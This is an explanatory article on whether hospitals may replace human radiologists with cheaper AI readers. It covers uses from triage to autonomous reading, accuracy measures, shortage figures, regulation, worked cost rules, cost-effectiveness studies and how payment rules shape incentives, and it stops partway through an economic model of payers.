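# Cheaper AI readers and human oversight of medical scans in hospitals

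## What does an automated reader do, and who checks it?

Radiology is the branch of medicine that uses X-rays, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and ultrasound to look for disease. Radiologists are the doctors who interpret the images, and an interpretation that ends in a written report is called a read. An automated reader is software that interprets a scan and produces a finding, a classification or a report. It can do part of a radiologist's work for less money. Some people expect buyers to take the cheaper read even where a human check protects patients. Others think that payment rules and professional interests already keep more human review in place than patients need. Both positions depend on who still looks at the scan after the software has processed it.

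### One chest X-ray, from order to report

Chest X-rays are a fair example because they make up around 40% of all diagnostic imaging, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a lifelong smoker arrives at an emergency department with a cough and recent weight loss. The emergency doctor orders a chest X-ray and writes the reason on the request. A radiographer positions the patient and takes the image, which joins a list of scans waiting to be read. A radiologist compares it with any older images and dictates a report that gives the findings and then a short conclusion. The radiologist signs the report and is responsible for it (in Britain the law requires a human signatory). The emergency doctor then uses the report to decide whether to treat the patient, send him home or order another test.

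The report has to do more than describe the image. Nash and colleagues give the example of this same patient, who may need a CT scan even if his X-ray is normal, because of his smoking and weight loss. Software that receives only the image cannot take that history into account.

Emergency doctors often cannot wait for the signed report, so they act on a preliminary read, a provisional interpretation that may come from a trainee or from a radiologist at another site overnight. The responsible radiologist signs the final read, sometimes the next morning, and it can overturn the preliminary one after the patient has gone home. The reader is not always a radiologist. In the United States, radiologists interpreted 72.1% of the scans of patients in traditional Medicare, the public insurance for older people, in 2022, and other clinicians, especially cardiologists, read the rest, according to AuntMinnie's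 *HPI* report.

Breast screening works differently because the women who attend have no symptoms. In European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and if they disagree, a discussion or a third reader settles whether to call the woman back. Vara, a Berlin company that sells screening software, says around 97% of mammograms are normal. Radiologists therefore spend nearly all of their reading time confirming that nothing is wrong, which is why screening attracts people who want to automate reading.

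### Six uses, from most human reading to least

Triage leaves the most to the radiologist. The software examines scans as they arrive and moves suspicious ones up the list, but the radiologist still reads every scan in full. The Royal College of Radiologists, the British professional body, doubts that this shortens a backlog, because reordering the list doesn't reduce the number of scans on it.

Marking tools add marks to the scan, which the radiologist still sees in full. The older kind, computer-aided detection, outlines a region and leaves the radiologist to judge whether it matters. Computer-aided diagnosis also grades how suspicious the region is. These tools can slow radiologists down as well as save them time. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, 58% of British departments used software to support interpretation. Of those, 13% reported less work,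 15% reported more, and nearly three-quarters noticed no change. One radiologist told the College that software for stroke scans slowed reporting because its results needed checking, were often wrong, and then had to be explained in the report.

Drafting tools go further. A generative model, of the same family as chatbots, processes the entire image and writes much of the report, so the radiologist sees the scan along with text that looks finished. In *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026), Louis Blankemeier, chief executive of the drafting company Cognita, describes the radiologist's new job as checking quality, editing, and reviewing statements. He calls this a hard problem, given how long some reports are. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten such models, told Palmer that they are weak at measuring findings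 and locating them precisely, and that they sometimes invent findings. Verification means a qualified person's own examination of the scan. When radiologists wrote every word of a report, signing it was hardly distinct from verifying it, but they can sign a draft after thorough verification or almost none.

Triage, marking and drafting are all assistive uses: a radiologist still reads every scan.

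In a double-reading programme, software can also replace one of the two readers. One radiologist still sees every mammogram, but a second sees it only if the software and the first reader disagree. People in the field call this software a "second reader", but they also use the term for software that backs up a radiologist who would otherwise have read alone, which removes no human reading. A buyer can't tell from the term alone which arrangement a vendor means.

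In rule-out, the software reports the scans it classifies as normal without human review and sends the rest to a radiologist. Vara obtained a European certificate for this in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, the certificate covers only organised screening, and at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram the software does not clear. Oxipit's ChestLink already held a European certificate for normal chest X-rays. How much work rule-out saves depends on what "normal" means, and Nash and colleagues found no agreed definition. An old, healed lung scar, for example, is abnormal under a strict definition but not under a looser one.

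In full autonomous use, the software reports every scan, including abnormal ones, without a radiologist looking at any of them. The working example is LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises a repeat test in twelve months. Rule-out is also a form of autonomous use, since the results it issues reach the patient's record unread, but a human still opens the scans it doesn't report.

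### Counting the mistakes

Three measures describe how well a reader, human or software, separates normal scans from abnormal ones. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal scans that the reader calls abnormal. Specificity is the share of normal scans that the reader calls normal. Negative predictive value is the share of scans called normal that really are normal. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 of them abnormal.

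| | Called abnormal | Called normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scans | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Normal scans | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| All scans | 549 | 451 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 99 out of 100 (99%), specificity is 450 out of 900 (50%), and negative predictive value is 450 out of 451 (about 99.8%). Under rule-out, the hospital would report the 451 scans in the "called normal" column as normal without a human reading them, including one from a patient who has a disease.

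The 50% figure is realistic. Developers can set the software's threshold so that it misses very little, but it then raises many false alarms. Nash and colleagues cite studies with sensitivity above 99% and specificity between 28% and 67%. At those specificities, the software in the example would take between a quarter and three-fifths of the scans off the radiologist's list, which is a wide range for a hospital trying to estimate the software's value.

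Negative predictive value also depends on the mix of patients. In a chest clinic where 400 of every 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, the same software would call 304 scans normal and be wrong about 4 of them, or one in 76, up from one in 451. A high value can also be misleading. If 97% of mammograms are normal, a program that called every one normal would have a negative predictive value of 97% but find no cancer. A vendor's percentage therefore means little without the software's sensitivity and the mix of patients used to calculate it.

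### Too few radiologists, and who employs them

The case for automated readers rests largely on a shortage of radiologists. In Britain the Royal College of Radiologists puts the shortfall of consultants at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, up from 29% a year earlier. It forecasts a shortfall of 40% by 2030. Small acute hospitals are worst off, at 43%. Complex imaging in England, mostly CT and MRI, grew by 9% in the latest year, while the number of consultants grew by 4.3%. More than a million scans in 2024/25 missed the 28-day target for a report. The College's later announcement, *‘Alarm bells should be ringing’*, gives 940,900 late results for England in the calendar year 2025.

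The College represents radiologists, and its shortfall is an estimate of how many more would be needed to meet demand within contracted hours, not a count of vacant posts. The figures on late reports are harder to dispute. But some of the shortfall is due to budgets: 38% of departments had a hiring freeze in 2025, and eleven doctors apply for every training place. Meanwhile, the health service spent £362 million on outside companies, overtime and temporary staff to get scans read, which the College calculates would pay for about 3,000 consultants. Some of the demand also looks avoidable. CT scans ordered from English emergency departments doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24 while attendances per head stayed level, and the College itself suspects that many requests don't benefit patients.

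The American shortage is milder, and the delays are on a different scale. A federal projection cited in Medicus Healthcare Solutions' *Navigating the Radiologist Shortage* puts the country 2,450 radiologists short in 2027. Medicus is a staffing firm with an interest in the subject, but it did not produce the number. *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage* (Jing, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts about 34,000 practicing radiologists, so the projected shortfall equals about 7% of that workforce. The paper also reports 1,930 openings on a single job board, while fewer than 1,400 doctors enter radiology training each year. Training places rose by a third between 2010 and 2025, but the number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The American College of Radiology expects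 the gap to stay roughly the same. Its research institute projects 20.9% more radiologists by 2055, with growth in imaging of between 17% for MRI and 25% for CT.

In the United States, the average time from scan to interpretation for Medicare patients rose from 2.2 hours in 2014 to 4.6 hours in 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Imaging delays surge as radiology workforce hits limits*. CT had the steepest increase over the decade, at 381%. Imaging Technology News (2026) reports that the same research institute found a further 27% rise for outpatient scans in 2024, which would put the average near six hours. American outpatients therefore typically wait hours for a read, while British outpatients may wait weeks, so an argument for unchecked software based on British backlogs does not fully apply to the United States.

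Who would buy the software depends on who employs the radiologist. Most British radiologists work for a public hospital. About one in ten works mainly for a teleradiology company, which reads scans remotely under contract, and around three in ten hospital radiologists do some of that work on the side. In the United States, the employer may be the hospital or a private group contracted to read its scans. In *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns*, Carey reports on 4,333 American job advertisements from early 2026: hospital systems placed 1,138, independent groups 1,046, groups owned by private equity 870 and academic centres 611. These figures give an idea of the mix of employers, though advertisements are not confirmed vacancies. Nearly half of the private-equity jobs required no on-site work, compared with 12.8% of those at hospitals.

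Some of these employers now also own the software. Radiology Partners, a large American practice, bought Cognita in late 2025. RadNet, which runs more than 400 imaging centres, owns the software maker DeepHealth and agreed in October 2026 to buy a teleradiology company. The people who decide how much human reading a scan gets at these firms also profit from the automated reader.

### What American regulators have allowed

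The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had authorised 1,430 devices with artificial intelligence by the end of 2025. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* counts 1,094 of them in radiology. Nearly all of the 1,430 came through a route called 510(k), a modest test in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Of 1,357 authorised devices, researchers had tested only three for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. But in 2026 the FDAturned down a petition from the developer Harrison.ai to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

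Cleared products may sort the worklist, mark and grade findings, or clean up images. Recent ones use newer technology for the same tasks. The chest X-ray tool in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) runs on a foundation model, a large model trained broadly and then adapted to many tasks, but it is cleared for the older task of marking suspected abnormalities. Another DeepHealth tool, cleared in August 2026, comes closer to writing the report. According to Healthcare Dive, it finds and characterises lesions on breast ultrasound and generates a report with key findings, while the radiologist keeps control of the final assessment. In the company's study of 16 radiologists, the tool cut interpretation time by 37%.

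No general report-drafting tool of the kind Blankemeier described has clearance. Three have a breakthrough designation, which gives a developer closer contact with the FDA and faster review but no permission to sell. Cognita received one in March 2026. Aidoc followed in June with First Read, which analyses chest X-rays broadly, but the designation covers only four life-threatening findings, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The third went to Harrison.ai in late November. Its press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), reports a pilot in which drafts cut reporting time by 49%. In a separate internal test, the drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, so the drafts also missed more than a third of them. According to the same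 release, only 16% of breakthrough devices have reached the market. Palmer found American practices already using drafting tools, but only in research studies approved by ethics boards.

The FDA has cleared no radiology product for autonomous use. In *Automation, not replacement*, Keen reports a survey of the field by Stanford radiologist Nancy Pham, whose one American example of an autonomous product was LumineticsCore, the retina test. Pham considered head CT scans an obvious candidate because emergency departments order many of them for minor injuries and headaches, and most are normal. Software that screened out the normal scans would free much of radiologists' time. But Pham thought the safety bar would be extremely high, because a missed brain bleed leaves little chance to correct the mistake.

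## Why might a hospital choose the cheaper reader?

On 25 March 2026, three New York hospital executives discussed doing without radiologists for some work, on a panel held by the local business paper Crain's New York Business. One of them, Mitchell Katz, is a doctor of internal medicine who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," Katz said, if hospitals were ready to take on the regulators. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* describes a plan for AI to rule out normal mammograms, with radiologists checking only the abnormal ones. Katz expected "major savings" and thought hospitals could offer screening to more women.

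Katz asked the other executives whether they had any reason not to push New York State to let software read images without a radiologist. Sandra Scott, who heads One Brooklyn Health, agreed with the idea. Her hospital is a small safety-net institution, meaning that it treats people whether or not they can pay, and its margins are tight. "It would be a game-changer," she said. (New York's permission would not be enough, since the FDA has cleared no radiology product for autonomous use.)

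David Lubarsky, who heads the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, said that his hospitals already had great success with such software and that it was "actually better than human beings" at finding breast cancer. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes the comparison to Katz. Lubarsky also said that for women not at high risk, a negative result is wrong about 3 times in 10,000.

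Radiologists were furious. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading would kill patients straight away, and that hospitals will happily save money at patients' expense wherever the law lets them. Doctors Council (2026), the union for doctors in Katz's own hospitals, called on management to "value healers over algorithms". In *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists* (Hall, 2026), Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School pointed out that aircraft have been able to fly themselves for decades, and said he would still choose the plane with two pilots. Unlike a passenger choosing a flight, a patient in an emergency department doesn't choose who reads the X-ray, because the hospital has already decided.

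Katz has an incentive to cut payroll, and the critics earn their living from reading scans, so neither side's confidence is strong evidence on its own. The economic argument can be checked separately.

### The argument, step by step

A hospital could drop a useful human check through ordinary budgeting. Each additional scan takes a radiologist's time, which someone has to pay for, while software that is already installed needs only some computing. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* reports that using a language model to check a written report for errors cost between $0.00035 and $0.00347. Analysing an image takes more computing than analysing text, but a vendor that charges $2 a scan is probably charging mostly for things other than computing.

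The hospital can't save much of that difference while a radiologist reads every scan, because it pays for both. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (2025) modelled radiologists' work task by task and found that the detection and triage tools already on the market barely reduce it, which fits what most British departments told the Royal College of Radiologists. Tools that draft reports or take over whole studies reduce it more. Large savings on reading therefore require fewer paid human reads, or at least much shorter ones.

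The hospital can also judge the price of a read far more easily than its quality. The price is on the invoice, but a missed cancer may come to light a year or more later, perhaps at a different hospital, and nobody can tell from one case whether a radiologist would have caught it. Comparing miss rates reliably would take a very large number of scans. Suppose radiologists miss disease in 5 scans out of 10,000 and the software misses it in 8. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, a hospital would have to follow up about 113,000 scans read by radiologists and as many read by software. At 20,000 scans a year, this would take more than eleven years.

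Even a hospital that knew its exact miss rate would bear only part of the harm from missed disease. The patient loses health or years of life. Whoever insures her when the disease is found pays to treat it at a more advanced stage, and in the United States this is often a new insurer, since most people move to Medicare at 65. The hospital loses money if she sues successfully or the case damages its reputation.

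The last reason is competition. A hospital or reading company that keeps the human check has higher costs than one that doesn't, and if customers can't see the difference in quality, the cheaper firm wins the contracts. This reason has the least evidence behind it, because American firms can't yet compete this way. In AuntMinnieEurope's *Who will get rich out of radiology AI?*, Ruthven and Agten (2025) point out that earlier waves of automation raised efficiency and reduced labour's share of income, and they advise some radiologists to seek part-ownership of a practice. But their argument is about who keeps the savings and has little bearing on whether patients get worse care.

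### A rule for dropping the human

A short calculation captures most of this. Let *f* be the fee for a human read and *m* the cost of the machine read. Let *d* be the number of extra misses per scan when no human looks, *L* the hospital's loss from each miss, and *H* the full harm from each miss, including the hospital's share. The hospital saves money by dropping the human when

*f* − *m* > *dL*

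Patients as a group gain only when

*f* − *m* + *v* > *dH*

where *v* is the value, per scan, of getting results faster or offering scans to more people. The saving *f* − *m* appears in the patients' condition because money not spent on reading can pay for other care. If the hospital's owners keep that money, patients gain only when *v* alone exceeds *dH*.

Every figure in this example is an assumption. A human read costs $20 and a machine read costs $2. Dropping the human read causes 3 extra misses per 10,000 scans. Each miss does $400,000 of harm, of which the hospital bears $40,000. The faster result is worth nothing.

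| | Per scan | 20,000 scans a year |
|---|---|---|
| Saved on reading (*f* − *m*) | $18 | $360,000 |
| Hospital's loss from extra misses (*dL*) | $12 | $240,000 |
| Full harm from extra misses (*dH*) | $120 | $2,400,000 |

The hospital drops the human reader because doing so leaves it $6 better off per scan. For everyone affected, including the hospital, the decision results in a net loss of $102 per scan, and six more patients a year go home with a disease that a radiologist would have found.

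With these prices, the hospital saves money if extra misses stay below 4.5 in 10,000, but patients gain only if the rate stays below 0.45 in 10,000. Between those rates, the hospital's interest conflicts with its patients'. The range is wide because the hospital bears only a tenth of the harm. The amount a hospital actually pays after an error depends on the law, and a higher *L* would narrow the range.

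With the same numbers, a company selling unchecked reads has costs of $14 a scan, including expected losses. It could charge $15 and make a profit, while a rival that pays a radiologist $20 for each read would lose money at that price.

Katz's proposal changes the calculation because, under rule-out, the hospital saves the human fee only on scans the software clears. In the invented chest X-ray example, the software called 451 of every 1,000 scans normal. The hospital would avoid a $20 fee on 45% of scans but pay $2 on all of them, saving about $7 a scan. That is less than the $12 expected loss, so this hospital would keep radiologists reading every scan. If the software cleared 90% of scans, the saving would be $16, and the hospital would let the software clear scans alone. This helps explain why the executives talked about mammograms, where nearly every scan is normal.

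The rule also leaves out false alarms, which can cost more than the reading itself when each one leads to another scan or a biopsy. And it treats *d* as fixed, although software can become less accurate when a hospital's scanners or patients change. A hospital would therefore have to keep measuring *d* after buying the software.

The value of speed, *v*, could outweigh some extra misses, but with the figures above it would have to exceed $102 a scan. That seems a lot for an American outpatient who waits a few hours, but less so for a British patient who waits weeks. The review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) includes one study in which the software's results were ready on average 819 minutes (nearly 14 hours) before the radiologists' reports. The value of getting results that much sooner depends on the patient's condition.

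The conclusion reverses if *d* is zero or negative, meaning that the software misses no more disease than the human arrangement it replaces. Such software satisfies both conditions whenever it is cheaper. Insisting on the radiologist then wastes $18 a scan, and if the software misses 3 fewer cases in 10,000, it also does $120 of harm. The whole dispute therefore depends on the sign and size of *d*, which have to be measured in accuracy trials.

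Lubarsky's "3 times out of 10,000" is the share of negative results that turn out to be wrong. To get *d*, one would also need to know how often radiologists would have been wrong about the same women. If they would have been wrong 5 times in 10,000, the software is better and *d* is about minus 2 in 10,000. If they would have been wrong once, *d* is about plus 2 in 10,000, and at the assumed prices the hospital would still save money while the harm came to $80 a scan. Lubarsky may be right that the software is more accurate than people, but we can't tell from this number. And the results at Westchester presumably come from software used alongside radiologists.

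### What the software costs

The assumed $20 for a human read is plausible for a plain X-ray. According to Radiology Business (2026), American radiologists earn $571,000 on average, up 9% in a year. At an assumed 20,000 reads a year, that is about $29 a read, and X-rays take less time than CT or MRI. In Delve's *For AI to reshape radiology, policymakers need to act*, a Canadian radiologist estimates from four years of community practice that about nine in ten outpatient X-rays are either clearly normal or so plainly abnormal that a junior trainee could draft the report in under a minute. The radiologist wants the savings from automating these X-rays but warns that careless automation could drive away the people needed for complex scans, a risk that neither inequality includes.

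The $2 for software is harder to defend as a general figure. Kocak, Ponsiglione and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology AI and sustainability paradox*, put licences at roughly €10,000 to €100,000 a year for a single application, excluding deployment costs. At the upper price, a hospital with 50,000 suitable scans a year pays €2 for each, but one with 5,000 pays €20, which leaves little or no saving over paying a radiologist. The radiologist Rishi Seth also notes, in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, that most products look for a single finding on a single type of scan. An abdominal CT scan can show dozens of different problems, so a hospital would need many such licences, or a much broader product, before it could replace the radiologist.

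Installation can cost more than the licence. *Artificial Intelligence in Prostate MRI*, a review, gives $100,000 to $500,000 to get a system running, over $1 million where a site needs custom integration, and $20,000 to $100,000 a year for maintenance. If a hospital spends $300,000 at the start, spreads it over five years, and pays $60,000 a year for upkeep, these costs come to $60 a scan at 2,000 prostate scans a year. Eliot Siegel, a radiologist at the University of Maryland, complains in RSNA's *Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption* that economic models largely leave out such costs, including cybersecurity, staff training and testing the software on local patients.

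National programmes pay much less. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection in the UK*, use a licence fee of £2.02 per mammogram. Setting up and overseeing the software adds £3.89, for a total of £5.91. A human read costs £25.11 in staff time, so replacing one of the two readers saves about £19 per mammogram, before counting any change in the number of disagreements that need settling. The gap between *f* and *m* is therefore real in at least one large programme.

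The type of contract also matters. Isabel Molwitz, a radiologist in Hamburg who led a review of the economic evidence, recommends fixed prices over payment per scan, according to RSNA. This is sensible advice for a busy hospital, but under a fixed price each additional scan adds nothing to the software bill, so the hospital has a stronger reason to use the software wherever it can.

### What the cost-effectiveness studies found

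Hill and Roadevin's study is the most useful test of the argument because it prices both the human readers and the harm from missed cancers. They simulated the British programme, which invites women for a mammogram every three years from age 50 until they turn 71. They took the software's accuracy relative to human readers from ScreenTrustCAD, a large Swedish trial, and applied it to British data. They measured health gains in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health. The table compares each arrangement with today's two human readers over a woman's lifetime.

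| Who reads | Change in cost per woman | Change in QALYs per woman | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans (today) | – | – | 1,545 |
| One human and software | −£31.07 | +0.00019 | 1,506 |
| Software alone | −£159.55 | +0.00009 | 1,535 |
| Two humans and software | +£72.79 | +0.00023 | 1,491 |

Software alone saves the most money, but its effect on health is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.00077 QALYs per woman to a gain of 0.00094, or from about seven hours of healthy life lost to about eight gained. British appraisals commonly value a QALY at £20,000. At that rate, the largest loss in that interval is worth £15.40 per woman, about a tenth of the saving. Hill and Roadevin therefore give software alone a 100% probability of being the most cost-effective choice, and doubling its price didn't change the ranking.

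But the sign of *d* in this study depends on the comparison. Software alone finds slightly more cancers at screening than two human readers do (4,698 against 4,621 per 100,000 women) and prevents ten more deaths. It finds 142 fewer cancers than one human working with software, and 29 more women die. Keeping that human reader protects patients but still fails the standard economic test. It would cost about £12.8 million per 100,000 women, or about £443,000 for each death prevented.

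The hospital in the worked example drops the human because it doesn't pay for most of the harm. The British calculation includes the harm, but values it too low to justify the expense of a human reader. Someone could reasonably object to that valuation. The 29 deaths correspond to only about 10 QALYs, partly because the model discounts future costs and health by 3.5% a year, and many of the deaths come decades after a woman's first invitation. Anyone who would pay more than £443,000 to prevent a death from breast cancer should want to keep the human reader.

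*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (2026) reports a less favourable result for software working alone. In its model, software alone missed 85 cancers, compared with 144 for conventional double reading, but raised 4,097 false alarms. Following these up helped make it 1.35 million Singapore dollars more expensive overall than double reading. Using software to assist human readers had the best economic result. A hospital that looked only at its reading budget would have seen a saving from software alone, because the extra tests would appear elsewhere in the accounts.

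There is little evidence on costs outside breast screening. The 2026 review of autonomous chest X-ray classification found one study of costs, which reported a 43.7% reduction over five months. Five months is too short to show what most missed cancers eventually cost. Molwitz and colleagues began with 1,879 studies of AI from nearly 15 years, and only 1% measured economic outcomes well enough to include. Molwitz told RSNA that modelling studies often show lower costs than real-world data, which is a reason to be careful with the British result as well.

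A second review, by Gregory and colleagues, covered 31 economic studies of AI in radiology. Nearly all found the software cost-effective, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *The cost of AI, and finding its breakeven point*, but fewer than half counted the cost of adopting it and only one followed patients' long-term outcomes. OC Academy's *Is Radiology AI Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports that only 16 of the 31 were full economic evaluations. Economic studies of AI across medicine have a similar problem. Only four of those included in *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* (2025) counted indirect costs. A study that omits installation costs and ends before missed cancers appear will tend to favour the software. If the cost argument is right, buyers overlook these same costs.

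Hospital finance staff may not rely on such studies. At a conference covered by AuntMinnieEurope, Anna Barnes, who evaluates AI at Guy's and St Thomas's in London, said that a national case built on QALYs isn't the business case a finance director needs. The director wants to know which budget pays for the software and which one gets the saving. Barnes has also found that hospitals work so differently that a cost model built for one rarely works at another. Her comments support the claim that buyers respond to visible savings, but also suggest that many will be slow to buy anything.

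### Must the software replace someone to pay for itself?

A Radiology Business headline on 24 April 2026 summarised some experts' view as "AI not 'economically viable' if it doesn't replace at least some radiologists". Hill and Roadevin's model is consistent with that view for software that only helps a radiologist interpret images. In the model, adding software to two human readers saves the most lives but costs £317,423 for each QALY gained, about sixteen times the British threshold, while using it with only one human reader saves money.

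The headline is too broad to cover all AI in radiology. Molwitz found some of the clearest benefits in two uses that don't replace a radiologist: software that speeds up MRI so that one scanner can handle more patients, and systems that make sure patients return for follow-up scans, which the hospital can bill for. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* draws on the same evidence and reports savings of up to $242 per patient from AI-based lung cancer screening, with the strongest gains where software affects the whole course of care. Siegel thinks the fastest returns come from office work such as summarising old reports. Participants in *Anticipating Moral and Economic Considerations, Opportunities, and Potential Frictions for AI* (2026), a study of people with a stake in medical imaging, also expected savings from automated scheduling and administration.

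A hospital short of money can profit from AI in other ways before it stops using human readers. But Molwitz told RSNA that AI is most likely to save money when it replaces scarce staff or reduces follow-up imaging, and radiologists are scarce and expensive.

Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public hospitals and clinics, doubts that the saving is worth pursuing. In AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, a report from a radiology conference in April 2026, he replied to Katz with figures from his own department, which has a budget of $9.2 billion and expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. Its revenue is largely fixed, so any gain from AI has to come from lower costs. Radiologists account for less than 1% of the budget, and Brunner concludes that replacing all of them would not rescue the department's finances. Seth gives the same share for hospitals in general, though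 he works for Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists and would lose customers if hospitals replaced them.

One percent of $9.2 billion is $92 million, so the most Los Angeles could save is under 8% of its projected deficit. Brunner is right that this would not close the gap, but a hospital system facing large cuts will consider much smaller savings. Under the decision rule, a hospital compares the saving on each scan with the loss on that scan, whatever share of its budget goes to radiology. A stronger reason for restraint is the cost of getting permission. Brunner expects plaintiffs' lawyers, legislators and lobbying organisations to resist the change, and a single hospital would have to pay to overcome that resistance while every other hospital shared the benefit. At the New York forum, Katz was asking other chief executives to join the effort.

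## How do payment rules change the amount of human review?

The hospital in the worked example paid $20 for each human read and collected nothing for it, so it saved money on every read it dropped. Many American hospitals are in a different position. Medicare divides its payment for a scan into a technical component, for the machine and the staff who run it, and a professional component, for the interpretation. If an independent group of radiologists collects the professional component, the group loses that fee when the hospital lets software do the reading, but the hospital doesn't save it. Payment rules therefore affect who gains from removing a human read and who has a reason to defend it.

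### Who keeps the saving

Under fee-for-service, an insurer pays for each service, such as a report on a scan. Suppose the insurer pays a radiology practice $20 per read, and the radiologist's time costs the practice $10. If software halves that time, the practice keeps an extra $5, less the cost of the software, and the insurer still pays $20. If the software instead issues the report without a radiologist and the insurer stops paying for an interpretation, the insurer saves $20 and the practice loses its $10 margin. The practice would therefore want to buy software that speeds up its radiologists, but it has good reason to oppose software that replaces their reads.

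Medicare takes back some of the gains from faster work. In 2026 it credited 2.5% less physician work to services that doctors don't bill by time, partly because technology improves, according to McDermott+'s *A Halloween “treat”*. AuntMinnie's *Imaging societies sound off on CMS MPFS final rule for 2026* lists interpreting diagnostic images as one of these services. Medicare will apply the adjustment every three years, according to the American College of Radiology's *Detailed Summary of Radiology Provisions in the 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* (2026). The cut applies to radiologists whether or not they have AI software.

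Fixed payment is one sum per case or per period, however many services the patient receives. Medicare pays hospitals this way for inpatient stays, with the amount based on diagnosis and severity, according to *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary*. A hospital that pays for reads out of a fixed sum keeps all the money it saves by dropping a read. But American radiologists usually bill Medicare separately, even for inpatients, so the clearer examples are public systems that pay for reading from a set budget, such as British hospitals or the Los Angeles County department.

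A radiologist on a flat salary earns the same whether or not software removes scans from the day's list, and the employer decides how to use the freed time. But some employed radiologists are paid by relative value units, Medicare's measure of the work in each service, which gives them the same incentives as fee-for-service. Breast radiologists have recently moved mainly to this kind of pay. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026), breast radiologist Wendie Berg says that this change and autonomous software together could sharply alter their earnings.

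When a hospital uses an outside reading company, the contract determines who saves money when software reduces radiologists' work. If the hospital pays $20 a read and the company's radiologists work faster with software, the company keeps the savings until the contract comes up for renewal. If the hospital runs the software itself and sends out only the scans the software doesn't clear, the hospital keeps the savings. If the hospital pays a flat annual sum, the company makes more profit each time it avoids a human read.

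### Why radiologists might support software and then oppose it

Three Australian economists, Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik (2026), in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*, built a mathematical model of how providers could change sides as software improves. The providers are professionals whom a payer pays per read, together with the practices that bill for them. They can influence the payer through lobbying, advisory roles or public statements. For each case that the payer switches to care using AI, the providers gain

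*s*(*q*) = *B*(*q*) − *θx*(*q*)

Here *q* is the software's capability, *B* is what providers save when software assists them, and *x* is the number of paid reads per case that they lose when software works alone. Their margin on a read, *θ*, is the fee minus the value of the radiologist's time.

In the paper's example the fee is 1, the margin is 0.5 and assistance saves 0.25, the same proportions as in the $20 read above. Reports vary in difficulty along a bell curve. Software can assist with a report once *q* reaches its difficulty, but can replace the radiologist only when *q* is one full unit (one standard deviation) higher, because nobody will catch its mistakes. With Φ(*q*) as the share of the bell curve below *q*, the gain is

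*s*(*q*) = 0.25Φ(*q*) − 0.5Φ(*q* − 1)

| Capability *q* | Reports software can assist with | Reports software can replace | Savings *B* | Lost income *θx* | Gain *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 2% | 0.04 | 0.01 | +0.03 |
| −0.19 | 42% | 12% | 0.11 | 0.06 | +0.05 |
| 0.69 | 75% | 38% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 1 | 84% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 98% | 84% | 0.24 | 0.42 | −0.18 |
| Very high | 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

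Early improvements mostly speed up reports that the radiologist still bills for, so the providers' gain rises. The gain peaks where a small improvement adds as much saving as it removes income. This happens when 0.25φ(*q*) = 0.5φ(*q* − 1), where φ is the height of the bell curve, so *q* = ½ − ln 2, or about −0.19. Past that point, lost income grows faster than savings. Total savings and total lost income are equal at a *q* of about 0.69, and beyond it the providers would be better off without the software. With a $20 fee, they gain at most about 95 cents a case and eventually lose $5 a case.

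Providers turn against software only if the income they eventually lose exceeds everything they save. They may never oppose software that takes measurements, because it saves a lot of time and removes few reads. Fooken and colleagues think opposition is plausible in screening, where most examinations are normal and software that reports normal scans autonomously would remove whole reads that assistance could only shorten.

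### Too little software and too many reports

The payer in the model decides which cases to switch to AI and how many human reads to require in those cases. It cares about patients but also responds to providers. In the example, it will give up a dollar of patient benefit if providers gain at least 75 cents.

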